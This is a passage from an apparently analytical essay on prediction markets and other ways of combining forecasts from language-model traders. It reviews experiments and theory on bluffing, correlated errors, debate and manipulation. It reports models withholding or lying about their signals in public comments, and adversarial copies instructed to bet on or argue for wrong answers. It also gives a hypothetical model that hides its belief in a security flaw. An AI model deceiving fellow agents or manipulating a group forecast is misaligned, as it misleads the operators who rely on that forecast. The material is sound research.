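A trader can also bluff by moving the price in a misleading direction and profiting later from the other trader's mistake. Suppose A has found a flaw in its component, so the contract on a secure release is worthless. A raises the price from 0.25 to 0.5, as if the component were sound, and loses 40.5 on this trade. If B's component is sound, B concludes that the release is secure and buys until the price reaches, say, 0.99. A then sells down to 0 and gains 460.5. B's component is sound half the time, so the bluff earns A about 190 on average, compared with 34.7 for waiting.

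This works only if B is naive. A rational B would allow for a possible bluff, which would shrink A's advantage. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) treats A's first trade as a choice of how much to reveal. It proves that the best rule A could commit to in advance is also part of an equilibrium without commitment, up to a negligible difference.

With the two tests, bluffing fails even against a naive opponent. If A's test indicates a flaw and A moves the price to 0.2 instead of 0.8, the move fools B but costs A so much that A's expected result falls from a profit of 19.3 to a loss of 7.9. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) likewise explains the contrast by noting that trading first matters more when the evidence overlaps, and exploiting the combined evidence matters more when it is complementary.

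Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, generalize this. They call signals substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and neither is much use alone for predicting it. If the signals are substitutes in a strong sense, traders reveal what they know as soon as they can in every equilibrium. If they are strong complements, traders hold back for as long as possible. Both results assume that the number of trades is limited and that different combinations of signals always lead to different beliefs. Chen and Waggoner also found that an operator cannot always choose a scoring rule that turns the signals into substitutes.

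A simpler option is for the operator to let each model trade only once. In every equilibrium, a trader is honest at its last opportunity because it has no later profits to protect. A model with only one opportunity therefore has no reason to delay or bluff for profit within the market.

### An experiment with AI traders

In theory, separable contracts should reveal everything the traders know if the traders are rational. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models come close to this. Three models traded in an LMSR market with b = 100, always in the same order, for three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round. They bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on three yes-or-no signals about its sales in different countries. The prompt listed which signals each trader knew, the past trades, and how far various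 purchases would move the price, so the models didn't need to do the market maker's arithmetic.

The problem had four versions, all with separable contracts. The ideal prices are those that rational traders would set if each considered only its current trade.

| Version | Each trader knows | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Ideal prices | Median probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
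| Easy | one signal | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | nearly 1 |
| Medium | one signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | nearly 1 |
| Hard | one signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | the other two traders' signals | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |

The hard version is the three-component example. The very hard version is a form of a well-known puzzle in which people can see the colour of everyone's hat except their own. Each trader sees that the other two traders' signals are yes but can't see its own, so each starts with a belief of 0.5. If traders 2 and 3 both had a no, trader 1 would know that the contract was worthless and would set the price at 0. A price of 0.5 therefore shows that at least one of them has a yes. If trader 3 had a no, trader 2 could infer that its own signal was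 yes. It would then know all three signals and move the price to 0 or 1. When trader 2 instead leaves the price at 0.5, trader 3 has to infer from the unchanged price that its own signal is yes. That makes three yes signals, so the contract is worthless.

The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and used eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Galanis formed twelve teams, eight with three copies of one model and four with a mix of models. The median probability assigned to the truth was 0.91 overall, but results were much worse on harder problems.

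The markets did worse on average than the medians suggest. The median log error was 0.09, but the mean was 5.2 because a minority of markets ended with the price almost exactly at the wrong extreme. The medium version is also a weak test of inference, since the last trader has a "no" and knows the answer without looking at the price. The easy version does require one inference, because the price would stay at 0.75 if nobody learned from anyone else's trade.

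Part of the success in the hard version was probably luck. Weaker teams' prices drifted towards about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard version, although the contract paid 1 in the hard version and 0 in the very hard one. Stronger teams' prices tended to stay near 0.5 in both. Each version used only one set of signals, so a team that habitually bought would look well informed whenever the contract paid 1.

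Galanis compares these results with experiments on people, who seldom manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. One study he cites estimates that 93% of people act rationally, but only 22% can handle four levels of reasoning about others' rationality. He also cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the private information.

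### What made no difference

Galanis found no significant effect on accuracy from allowing public comments, lengthening the market, or telling the models to plan ahead instead of maximizing the profit from the current trade. Changing the opening price had no effect on average either, but in the very hard version, the worst markets did worse when the price started closer to the truth.

Ostrovsky's theorem predicts these null results, but it also predicts that all four versions reach the truth, and they didn't. A simpler explanation is that the models could not use the extra rounds or the instruction to plan. The null results also differ in strength. The experiment could detect an effect of comments as small as 7% of the standard deviation of the error. But in the hard version, it could not reliably have detected an effect of the planning instruction on the median market even if the instruction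 had eliminated the error.

If each trader had stated its signals in its comments and the others had believed it, all three would have known the answer in every version. Instead, the models kept information to themselves. Each could write a private note to its future self alongside its public comment. The private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40, and the private note was longer 94% of the time. Word counts are a crude measure of secrecy, so Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. By this measure, withholding and lying were more common in the three harder versions than in the easy one.

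The models were not following a consistent plan, however. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market. They did so in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the trader would trade again. Traders 1 and 2 revealed hardly more at their own last trade, when they had nothing left to gain by hiding information. Trader 3 always traded in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could equally be a habit tied to the round number or to the third position. Neither habit fits a trader that works backwards from its own last trade.

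In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the same models what the first wave had found, including that public comments make no difference to accuracy. Accuracy did not improve. The gap between private and public text grew by about 15 words, and the comments became less truthful.

Teams that scored higher on a general index of AI capability had lower average errors, mainly because they avoided extreme mispricing. More capable models also earned more, though a model earned less when its team was more capable. This is encouraging for an operator who lets budgets carry over between questions. But earnings also depended on trading order. After adjusting for other factors, the first trader lost 58 on average, the second lost 100, and the third gained 20. If the order were fixed, budgets would partly reflect who traded last, so an operator should change the order from question to question.

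### Frontier models in April 2026

Galanis ran a third wave of 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a team of all three. In the table, a market is correct if its final price was within 0.1 of the contract's true value, hedged if the price was within 0.1 of 0.5, and confidently wrong if the price was more than 0.9 from the true value. The remaining markets ended between these ranges.

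| Version | January: correct | Hedged | Confidently wrong | April: correct | Hedged | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

In the very hard version, the frontier models were correct no more often than the earlier ones, but confidently wrong much less often. The four most capable teams in January had already shown most of this change, hedging in 56.2% of these markets and being confidently wrong in 9.0%. The price would be 0.5 if every trader used only its own signals.

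Galanis regards hedging as harmless for traders but unhelpful to anyone who wants to learn from the price. Hedging is still an improvement for an operator who reads prices as probabilities, because an uninformative 50% does less damage than a confident error. But it doesn't show that the market added anything. The average Brier penalty in April was about 0.29 in both the hard and the very hard version, worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.5 would have scored.

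The hard version deserves more attention than the very hard one, because evidence in practice is more likely to combine as it does in the hard version. The frontier models improved only slightly on it, and almost a fifth of their markets still ended with prices that strongly favored the wrong answer. Models released since then may do better. But Galanis told the models exactly what information each trader had, and a model trading on a real question usually has to guess this.

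### Other laboratory markets

Other experiments with AI traders have mostly tested whether the models can price an asset whose value everyone can calculate. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) adapted a classic experiment that tends to produce price bubbles among human participants. For 30 periods, traders could hold cash at 5% interest or an asset that paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, and the experimenters bought back the asset for 14 at the end, so 14 was the correct price throughout.

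Prices in markets of 20 copies of one model stayed much closer to this value than prices in human markets did. The mean squared error of the price was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-4o, 17 for Grok-2 and 26 for GPT-3.5, compared with 430 for the average price in 19 human markets. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are generally close to textbook rationality, but they classified only two of the six models as rational. They classified three as resembling humans and one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as erratic because the price in its markets fell well below 14 before recovering.

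They also ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third developed a bubble. Mixing different models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel out. Galanis cites a more recent experiment by Saxena and colleagues (2026), in which results also ranged from correct prices to speculative bubbles, and advanced models exploited less sophisticated ones.

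The traders in Henning and colleagues' markets had no private information about the asset's value. GPT-4o took part in both their experiment and Galanis's, so the choice of models does not fully explain the contrast between the two. Keeping the price close to a value that every trader can calculate is a different skill from inferring what another trader has seen.

### When all models have the same evidence

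Operators often give every model the same documents. The models then have no private evidence for a price to reveal, so Ostrovsky's theorem implies nothing about the result. Perfectly rational models with the same prior and the same evidence would agree. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan cite Robert Aumann's stronger 1976 theorem. It shows that two rational people who start with the same prior must have equal current probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge between them, even if their evidence differs.

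Real models disagree after reading the same documents because they start from different assumptions or make different mistakes. A trade then shows how another model judged the evidence, and treating it as new evidence would be an error. Chen and Waggoner point out that an exact copy of a signal can't improve any decision made by someone who already has the original.

The earlier two-coin example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten copies of a model all see the same flip land heads and trade in turn on whether the coin is two-headed. The first moves the price from 1/2 to 2/3, and the others should leave it there. But if each one assumes the earlier traders saw different flips, it doubles the odds again, and the price ends at 99.9%. Models that trade on shared evidence should therefore know that it is shared.

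Differences in judgment can still be useful. If two models make partly independent errors, each one's conclusion is a noisy signal of the truth, like the two tests for a flaw. Such signals tend to be substitutes, so the models have little reason to delay or bluff. But a model that sees a price different from its own estimate has to decide how much to trust the others' judgment, and even a market that reveals evidence perfectly doesn't help with that decision. The right amount of trust depends on the models' past accuracy and how correlated their errors are, as do the weights an operator chooses for an average.

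An operator who can show all the evidence to every model should usually do so rather than rely on the models to infer it from prices. In Galanis's experiment, anyone who saw all three signals would have known the answer, but market prices often didn't reflect it. Trading on private evidence makes more sense when the models can't share it, for example because they belong to competing companies or because the documents are confidential or too long for one model to read. The operator can then make the inference easier by opening a separate contract on each piece of evidence.

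## Markets compared with averaging, voting and debate

When every model can read the same documents, an operator doesn't need a market to pass evidence between them and can average their answers instead. Averaging takes fewer resources than running a market and works from the first question. A market is therefore worth running only if its prices are more accurate than a good average.

### Averages of many models

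In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament and took the median of their probabilities for each question. Douven (2026) reports in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

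The forecasting website Metaculus has since compared bots built on language models with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question less than a team of ten professionals. Chance could easily explain this gap (p = 0.935), which was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

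These scores are 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question 70%, a deficit of 0.26 means the other team gave it 69.8%, and a deficit of 12.08 means the other team gave it 62%.

In the spring 2026 round of the same series, Metaculus combined the forecasts of a team's bots with equal weight. It took the median on yes-or-no questions, the median for each option (rescaled to sum to one) on multiple-choice questions, and the average of the bots' distributions on numerical questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the questions both groups answered. The best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

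Pooling a few good bots therefore helped, and adding many weaker ones hurt. Metaculus used a leaderboard to reduce the weaker bots' influence without any trading. A market would also have reduced it, because those bots would have lost money.

Averaging can't make up for missing information. Douven asked fifteen models, from the small Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, about events on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the internet. On 94 questions settled after the models' training ended, the plain average had a Brier penalty of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by always saying 50%.

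Douven then fitted a logistic regression to 160 earlier questions, which gave each model its own weight. This reduced the penalty on the 94 new questions to 0.241. The size of a model's weight depended more on how far its errors differed from the other models' errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) than on its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Budgets can't produce this effect because they never fall below zero, so a market could use such a model's mistakes only if another trader learned to bet against it.

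The regression's result is still barely better than always forecasting 50%. Much of its advantage over the plain average probably came from moving overconfident forecasts towards 50%. Douven also extracted a simple formula that uses only the difference between the probabilities from Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. It scored 0.243, although it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%.

Results on old questions can also mislead an operator about how much weight to give each model. On Douven's original set of 208 questions, some of which were settled before the models' training ended, the average of the five small models had a penalty 35.8% higher than the average of the ten large ones. On the 94 new questions, the difference was only 8.9%. The large models had probably seen some of the earlier outcomes in training. A market that settles bets on old questions would have the same problem,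 because it would give large budgets to models that have memorized the answers.

### Supervisors and deliberation

A language model can also read several forecasts and write a combined one. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news separately and each produces a forecast. The table compares ways of combining the ten forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test.

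| Method | Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 and 0.1199 (two measurements) |
| A model picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A supervisor that searches for more evidence | 0.1125 |
| Mean, extremized | 0.1076 |

A model that only read the forecasts did worse than their mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. A more successful supervisor looked for points where the agents disagreed, ran new searches to settle them, and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in its correction. Its advantage over the mean was 0.0015, slightly less than the difference between the two measurements of a single random forecast. The searches also gave it evidence that wasn't reflected in the mean, so the result doesn't show that it combined the existing forecasts better.

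Extremizing by a fixed factor of √3 on the log-odds scale helped about four times as much. Alur and colleagues explain that their agents hedged, for example saying 60% when 85% was justified. Douven's models were overconfident, and the logarithmic pool, which tends to be more extreme than the linear pool, did worse there. Access to news probably accounts for much of the contrast. On 64 live questions, the Bridgewater system's penalty was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. An operator should therefore check whether an average is too moderate or too extreme before correcting it.

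In a deliberation, models read each other's forecasts and reasons and then revise their own. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested one round of this on 202 Metaculus questions, with groups of three models and the median as the group's forecast. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | p |
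|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation improved the mixed groups' log loss by about 4% and had no detectable effect on the copies. The improvement is uncertain because Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without adjusting for their number, and a standard adjustment would require p to be below 0.0125. The mixed groups were already better than the copies before deliberating, by 0.024 and 0.042, so using different models may have helped more than deliberation. Deliberation had no clear effect on calibration.

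The experiment is a weak test of whether models can pool private evidence by talking. The background information did not make even the initial forecasts more accurate, so the models had little worth sharing.

### Markets and polls with human forecasters

Researchers have compared trading and averaging much more thoroughly with people than with AI models. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a tournament. The researchers randomly assigned them to a prediction market or to a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores as feedback. Poll participants worked either alone or in teams. The market was a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to each other without a market maker.

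Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. In theory, markets should "always win", the co-author Philip Tetlock said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

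This comparison favours the polls for two reasons unrelated to averaging. Team members could share information and arguments, and the market lacked the market maker that Hanson designed for questions with few traders. Later work involving the same group of researchers addressed both.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade on geopolitical events and state their own probabilities. The aggregated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices, and a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. This is the cleanest evidence on the question because the forecasters and their information were the same for both methods. An operator of an AI market can easily repeat the comparison by asking each model for a probability before it trades and averaging the answers.

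*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which a market with an LMSR market maker was more accurate than a double auction, especially on questions with little trading. The paper also compares LMSR markets with team polls in the tournament's fourth season. Each system had a small crowd of elite forecasters, chosen from the top 2% in earlier seasons, and a crowd of other forecasters about three times as large.

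Markets and polls were statistically tied. The elite crowds clearly beat the larger ones in both systems, by much more than any difference between markets and polls. As with the Metaculus bots, choosing good forecasters mattered more than having many of them.

In the same study, Atanasov and colleagues found that the top traders did as well as the top poll forecasters when both groups took part in a later poll. Among everyone else, however, market earnings were a less reliable measure of skill from one season to the next than Brier scores. One large bet can decide a trader's earnings for a whole season, while each question has only a limited effect on a Brier score. An operator who wants to weight models by past accuracy could therefore learn the weights faster from scores than from budgets.

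Human market prices and AI forecasts can also complement each other. On 1,610 questions from a market with active trading, the Bridgewater system had a Brier penalty of 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, lowered the penalty to 0.106. On an easier set of questions from ForecastBench, where the system scored 0.075 and the price 0.097, adding the price did not help. Including a less accurate forecaster can therefore improve a combined forecast if its errors differ enough from those of the others.

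### Correlated errors and the effective number of forecasters

An average improves on its members because their errors partly cancel out. To see how much correlation reduces this benefit, suppose that N forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the average error has N terms for the individual variances and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

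(1/N²) × (Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²) = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

With n independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well as the correlated group:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

This is the effective number of forecasters. For ten forecasters with r = 0.7, it is 10/7.3, or about 1.37. As N grows it approaches 1/r, so no number of such forecasters is worth more than about 1.43 independent ones.

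| Correlation r | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 40 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.43 |

Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 gives a smaller expected squared error than averaging any number of them with a correlation of 0.7. This comparison assumes that each forecaster's errors average zero. If all the models lean the same way on a subject, averaging does not remove that bias.

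Correlation also undermines the usual rule for weighted voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weights for an operator who knows each model's accuracy. For a question with two possible answers, a model with accuracy x gets the weight ln(x/(1 − x)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. These weights are correct if the models err independently. Ten copies of the weaker model would have a total weight of 8.5 and outvote the better model whenever they all disagreed with it, although together they might be little more accurate than a single copy.

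Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 350 language models. According to Begin and colleagues, it found widespread correlated errors, which increased with the models' capability. Replacing weak models with stronger ones may therefore improve accuracy but reduce the benefit of combining them.

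### Ten copies in one market

Begin and colleagues measured this problem in their LMSR markets, mostly with copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question, with b = 100.

A copy saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence c exceeded the answer's price p, the program spent a fraction c − p of the copy's budget on that answer. At a price of 50%, a copy with $100 and 95% confidence would spend $45 and raise the price to 68%. A full Kelly bettor would have staked 90% of its budget. The copies nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, even when they were wrong, so the size of a bet gave little information about whether the answer was well founded.

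The errors of two honest copies had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding traders did not help. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies answered 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

Begin and colleagues report a main figure of 67.6% for ten traders, but it's unclear which market it describes. In the text, they attribute it to a market of ten honest copies. In their table of adversarial tests, they list the same figure, with the same margin of error, for nine honest copies and one adversary. Two other sets of markets with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%, with margins of error of 2.8 and 5.9 points. None of these results differs detectably from that of a single copy, so the evidence shows that the market added nothing, but it doesn't show that the market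 did harm.

A small example shows why more copies don't help. Suppose a model faces ten questions. It always answers five correctly and one incorrectly. It is right 80% of the time on two others and 20% of the time on the last two. One copy gets 70% right on average. A majority vote of many copies also gets 70%, because it is right on the two questions the model usually gets right and wrong on the two it usually gets wrong. The correlation between two copies' errors is 0.70, as in the experiment.

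Using many copies would still improve the probabilities in this example. If the operator used the share of copies that chose an answer as that answer's probability, the average Brier penalty would be 0.24, compared with 0.30 for a single copy's answer. Begin and colleagues report only the percentage of correct answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the market prices were better calibrated than one copy's stated confidence.

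Mixing model families lowers the correlation between errors. Begin and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B separately on the same test. Two runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. For two different models, the average was 0.40.

Begin and colleagues calculate that ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, but that would require ten different models. In a group of five Llama and five Qwen copies, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model, and the group is equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a mixed market.

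They also tried to make ten copies of Llama behave differently. Giving each copy a role, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference within the margin of error. Running the copies at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are) lowered the correlation by about as much, but accuracy was 66.0%.

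### The effect of preference training

Begin and colleagues trace the high correlation to preference training. Developers usually first train a model to imitate example answers, and many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair it is shown. Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same models from before and after DPO.

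| Model | Correlation before DPO | After | Accuracy before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose sharply in all three cases. The Princeton comparison is the weakest, because the earlier version was barely better than guessing and random guesses are uncorrelated. Further training on tasks with checkable answers raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation by only 0.03. Raising Llama's sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and left accuracy nearly unchanged. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%.

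These tests compare each model only with copies of itself. When copies answer separately, each answer is an independent draw from the same model, so a high correlation means the model answers a given question the same way nearly every time. The tests therefore show that preference training makes a model more consistent, but not that it makes models from different developers more alike, since Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between families only after training. The larger Tulu model's accuracy also rose by ten points, which few operators would give up to get more varied copies.

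### Markets and debate with adversaries

Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate. Each of ten Llama copies answered with a short explanation, read the others' answers, and answered again. In both the market and the debate, some copies were adversaries told to identify the correct answer and then bet on or argue for the other one.

| Honest copies | Adversaries | Market | Debate |
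|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate did better when at least half of the copies were honest, and the market did better when most were adversaries. Only the last row shows a difference larger than the margins of error. A likely reason for the market's resilience is that an adversary loses money when it bets against the truth and then has less to bet on the next question, whereas it loses nothing by making a misleading argument in a debate.

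The market's advantage is still of limited use, because its 59% accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing and below the 70.2% of one honest copy. An operator who can identify a single trustworthy model would do better to ask only that model.

Debate's lead among mostly honest copies does not seem to come from thinking about the question repeatedly. When a single copy revised its own answer over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. The starting figure is six points above the 70.2% that Begin and colleagues report elsewhere for one copy, so differences of a few points in these experiments mean little.

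In a further test, the program cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the price of the true answer was above a threshold. With a threshold of 65%, it cancelled almost half of the adversaries' bets, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight adversaries and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues conclude that adversaries hold back on their own, because overturning a price that strongly favors one answer is expensive in an LMSR market. They regard the effect as an upper bound, since overconfident copies bet heavily and so make prices harder to overturn.

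However, the test is weak evidence of deterrence. The program, rather than the models, made the decision to hold back, using a rule that, as Begin and colleagues describe it, depends on which answer is true. A market with eight adversaries also scored higher than the markets in which everyone was honest, which deterrence alone can't explain.

The adversaries' mistakes can probably explain this. An adversary that is wrong about the truth bets on the correct answer by accident. The rule allows this bet when the price of the correct answer is low, while the program cancels harmful bets once that price is high. The adversaries may therefore have corrected the honest copies on the questions that fool the model. A real attacker would have no reason to follow such a rule.

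### The comparison still missing

A search found no 2026 studies that compare a trading market with a weighted average using the same models and questions. Begin and colleagues compared their markets with a single copy and with debate, but not with a vote or an average of the same ten copies. Galanis used markets to test how well prices reveal private signals. Luo and colleagues beat a plain average with WALLA, a mechanism that involves no trading.

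The design of the experiment by Dana and colleagues would work for AI models. Each model would state a probability before every trade. The researchers would then compare the accuracy of the final price with that of three averages of the stated probabilities: a plain one, one weighted by past accuracy, and an extremized version of the weighted one. They would have to fit the weights and the extremizing factor on earlier questions. The participants should include several model families, since copies of one model would give any method little independent information to combine.

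Full Kelly bettors that never revised their probabilities would only reproduce the Bayesian average. The experiment would therefore have to record whether models revise their probabilities after seeing the price and whether they stake more on the questions where they are more accurate.

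## Manipulation by a single participant

A manipulator accepts a loss to make the group's probability wrong. A model that favours a software release might, for example, hide its belief that the release has a security flaw. The harm a manipulator can do depends on the rule that combines the reports and, in a market, on its budget and whether other traders correct the price.

### How far one participant can move the result

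Suppose nine models put the probability of a flaw at 90%, and a tenth reports 0% or bets against a flaw.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | yes, by nine to one |
| Median | 90% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 81% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0% |
| Logarithmic pool, reports limited to 1–99% | 82% |
| LMSR price (b = 100), manipulator has a budget of 20 and trades last | 74% |

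One of n equally weighted participants can move the mean by at most 1/n, which is 10 percentage points here. The logarithmic pool is vulnerable even if no one reports exactly 0%, since a single report of one in a billion would lower the result to 48%. An operator using this pool should therefore limit how extreme a report can be, although the limit also stops an honest model from expressing near-certainty.

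The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as manipulators are a minority. In this example, eight manipulators could not move it from 90%. But the median protects the result only if the honest models roughly agree. If one manipulator joins the three models from the opening case, which report 40%, 50% and 90%, it can put either the median or the mean anywhere from 45% to 70%.

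In an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader with a budget of 20 can raise a price from 50% to 59%, by the earlier formula for limited budgets. A trader with budget B can also lower a price from p to p × e^(−B/b), which is 41% in this example. On a single question, this is about as much influence as one of ten voters has over the mean.

A market's advantage over a linear pool appears over a series of questions. Suppose full Kelly bettors trade without a market maker, so that the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. A manipulator with a tenth of the wealth can lower the price of the true outcome by a tenth if it bets everything on the false one. This adds 0.105 to the market's log loss, but leaves the manipulator with nothing to bet on later questions. One of ten equal voters in a linear pool can do the same damage on every question, adding 10.5 over 100 questions.

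Spreading its bets over many questions doesn't help the manipulator either. Beygelzimer and colleagues' limit on a Kelly market's excess loss also applies to the nine honest models as a group. Whatever the manipulator does, the market's total log loss is at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, higher than the nine would have had without it. This assumes that the honest models don't let the price change their beliefs and that the manipulator never receives new money.

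### The cost of moving a price

Suppose an LMSR price is at 50%, which is the correct probability, and a manipulator pushes it to 90%. With b = 100, the manipulator gains 58.8 if the event happens and loses 160.9 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 51.1. A trader who moves the price back to 50% has the opposite result in each case, so the trader's expected gain equals the manipulator's expected loss.

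Macey and Enriques (2026) conclude in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that manipulation by trading is usually self-defeating for this reason, unless the manipulator can deceive others long enough to sell at the inflated price.

The reward for correcting small distortions is tiny, however. The table assumes that 50% is the correct probability and b is 100.

| Manipulated price | Manipulator's maximum loss | Manipulator's expected loss and corrector's expected gain | Corrector's maximum loss |
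|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 22.3 | 2.0 | 18.2 |
| 90% | 160.9 | 51.1 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 391.2 | 161.4 | 68.3 |

A trader who corrects a five-point error risks 9.5 for an expected gain of 0.5. A cautious trader may not bother, and a language model whose estimates vary by a few points may not notice the error.

Pushing a price towards an extreme takes more money than pushing it back, which favours the traders who correct it. But a manipulator that only wants the market to look undecided can move an extreme price towards the middle, which takes less money than restoring it. Lowering a correct price of 90% to 50% puts 58.8 at risk, with an expected loss of 36.8, while restoring it puts 160.9 at risk.

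A manipulator can also benefit from trading last, because nobody can correct the final trade before the market closes. An operator can reduce this problem by closing the market at a random time, or by giving every model another turn after a large price change.

### How a manipulator could improve accuracy

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. They adapt a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which some traders have information and others trade for unrelated reasons. Whoever sets the price sees only the combined orders. The informed traders profit from the unrelated trades, which are called noise.

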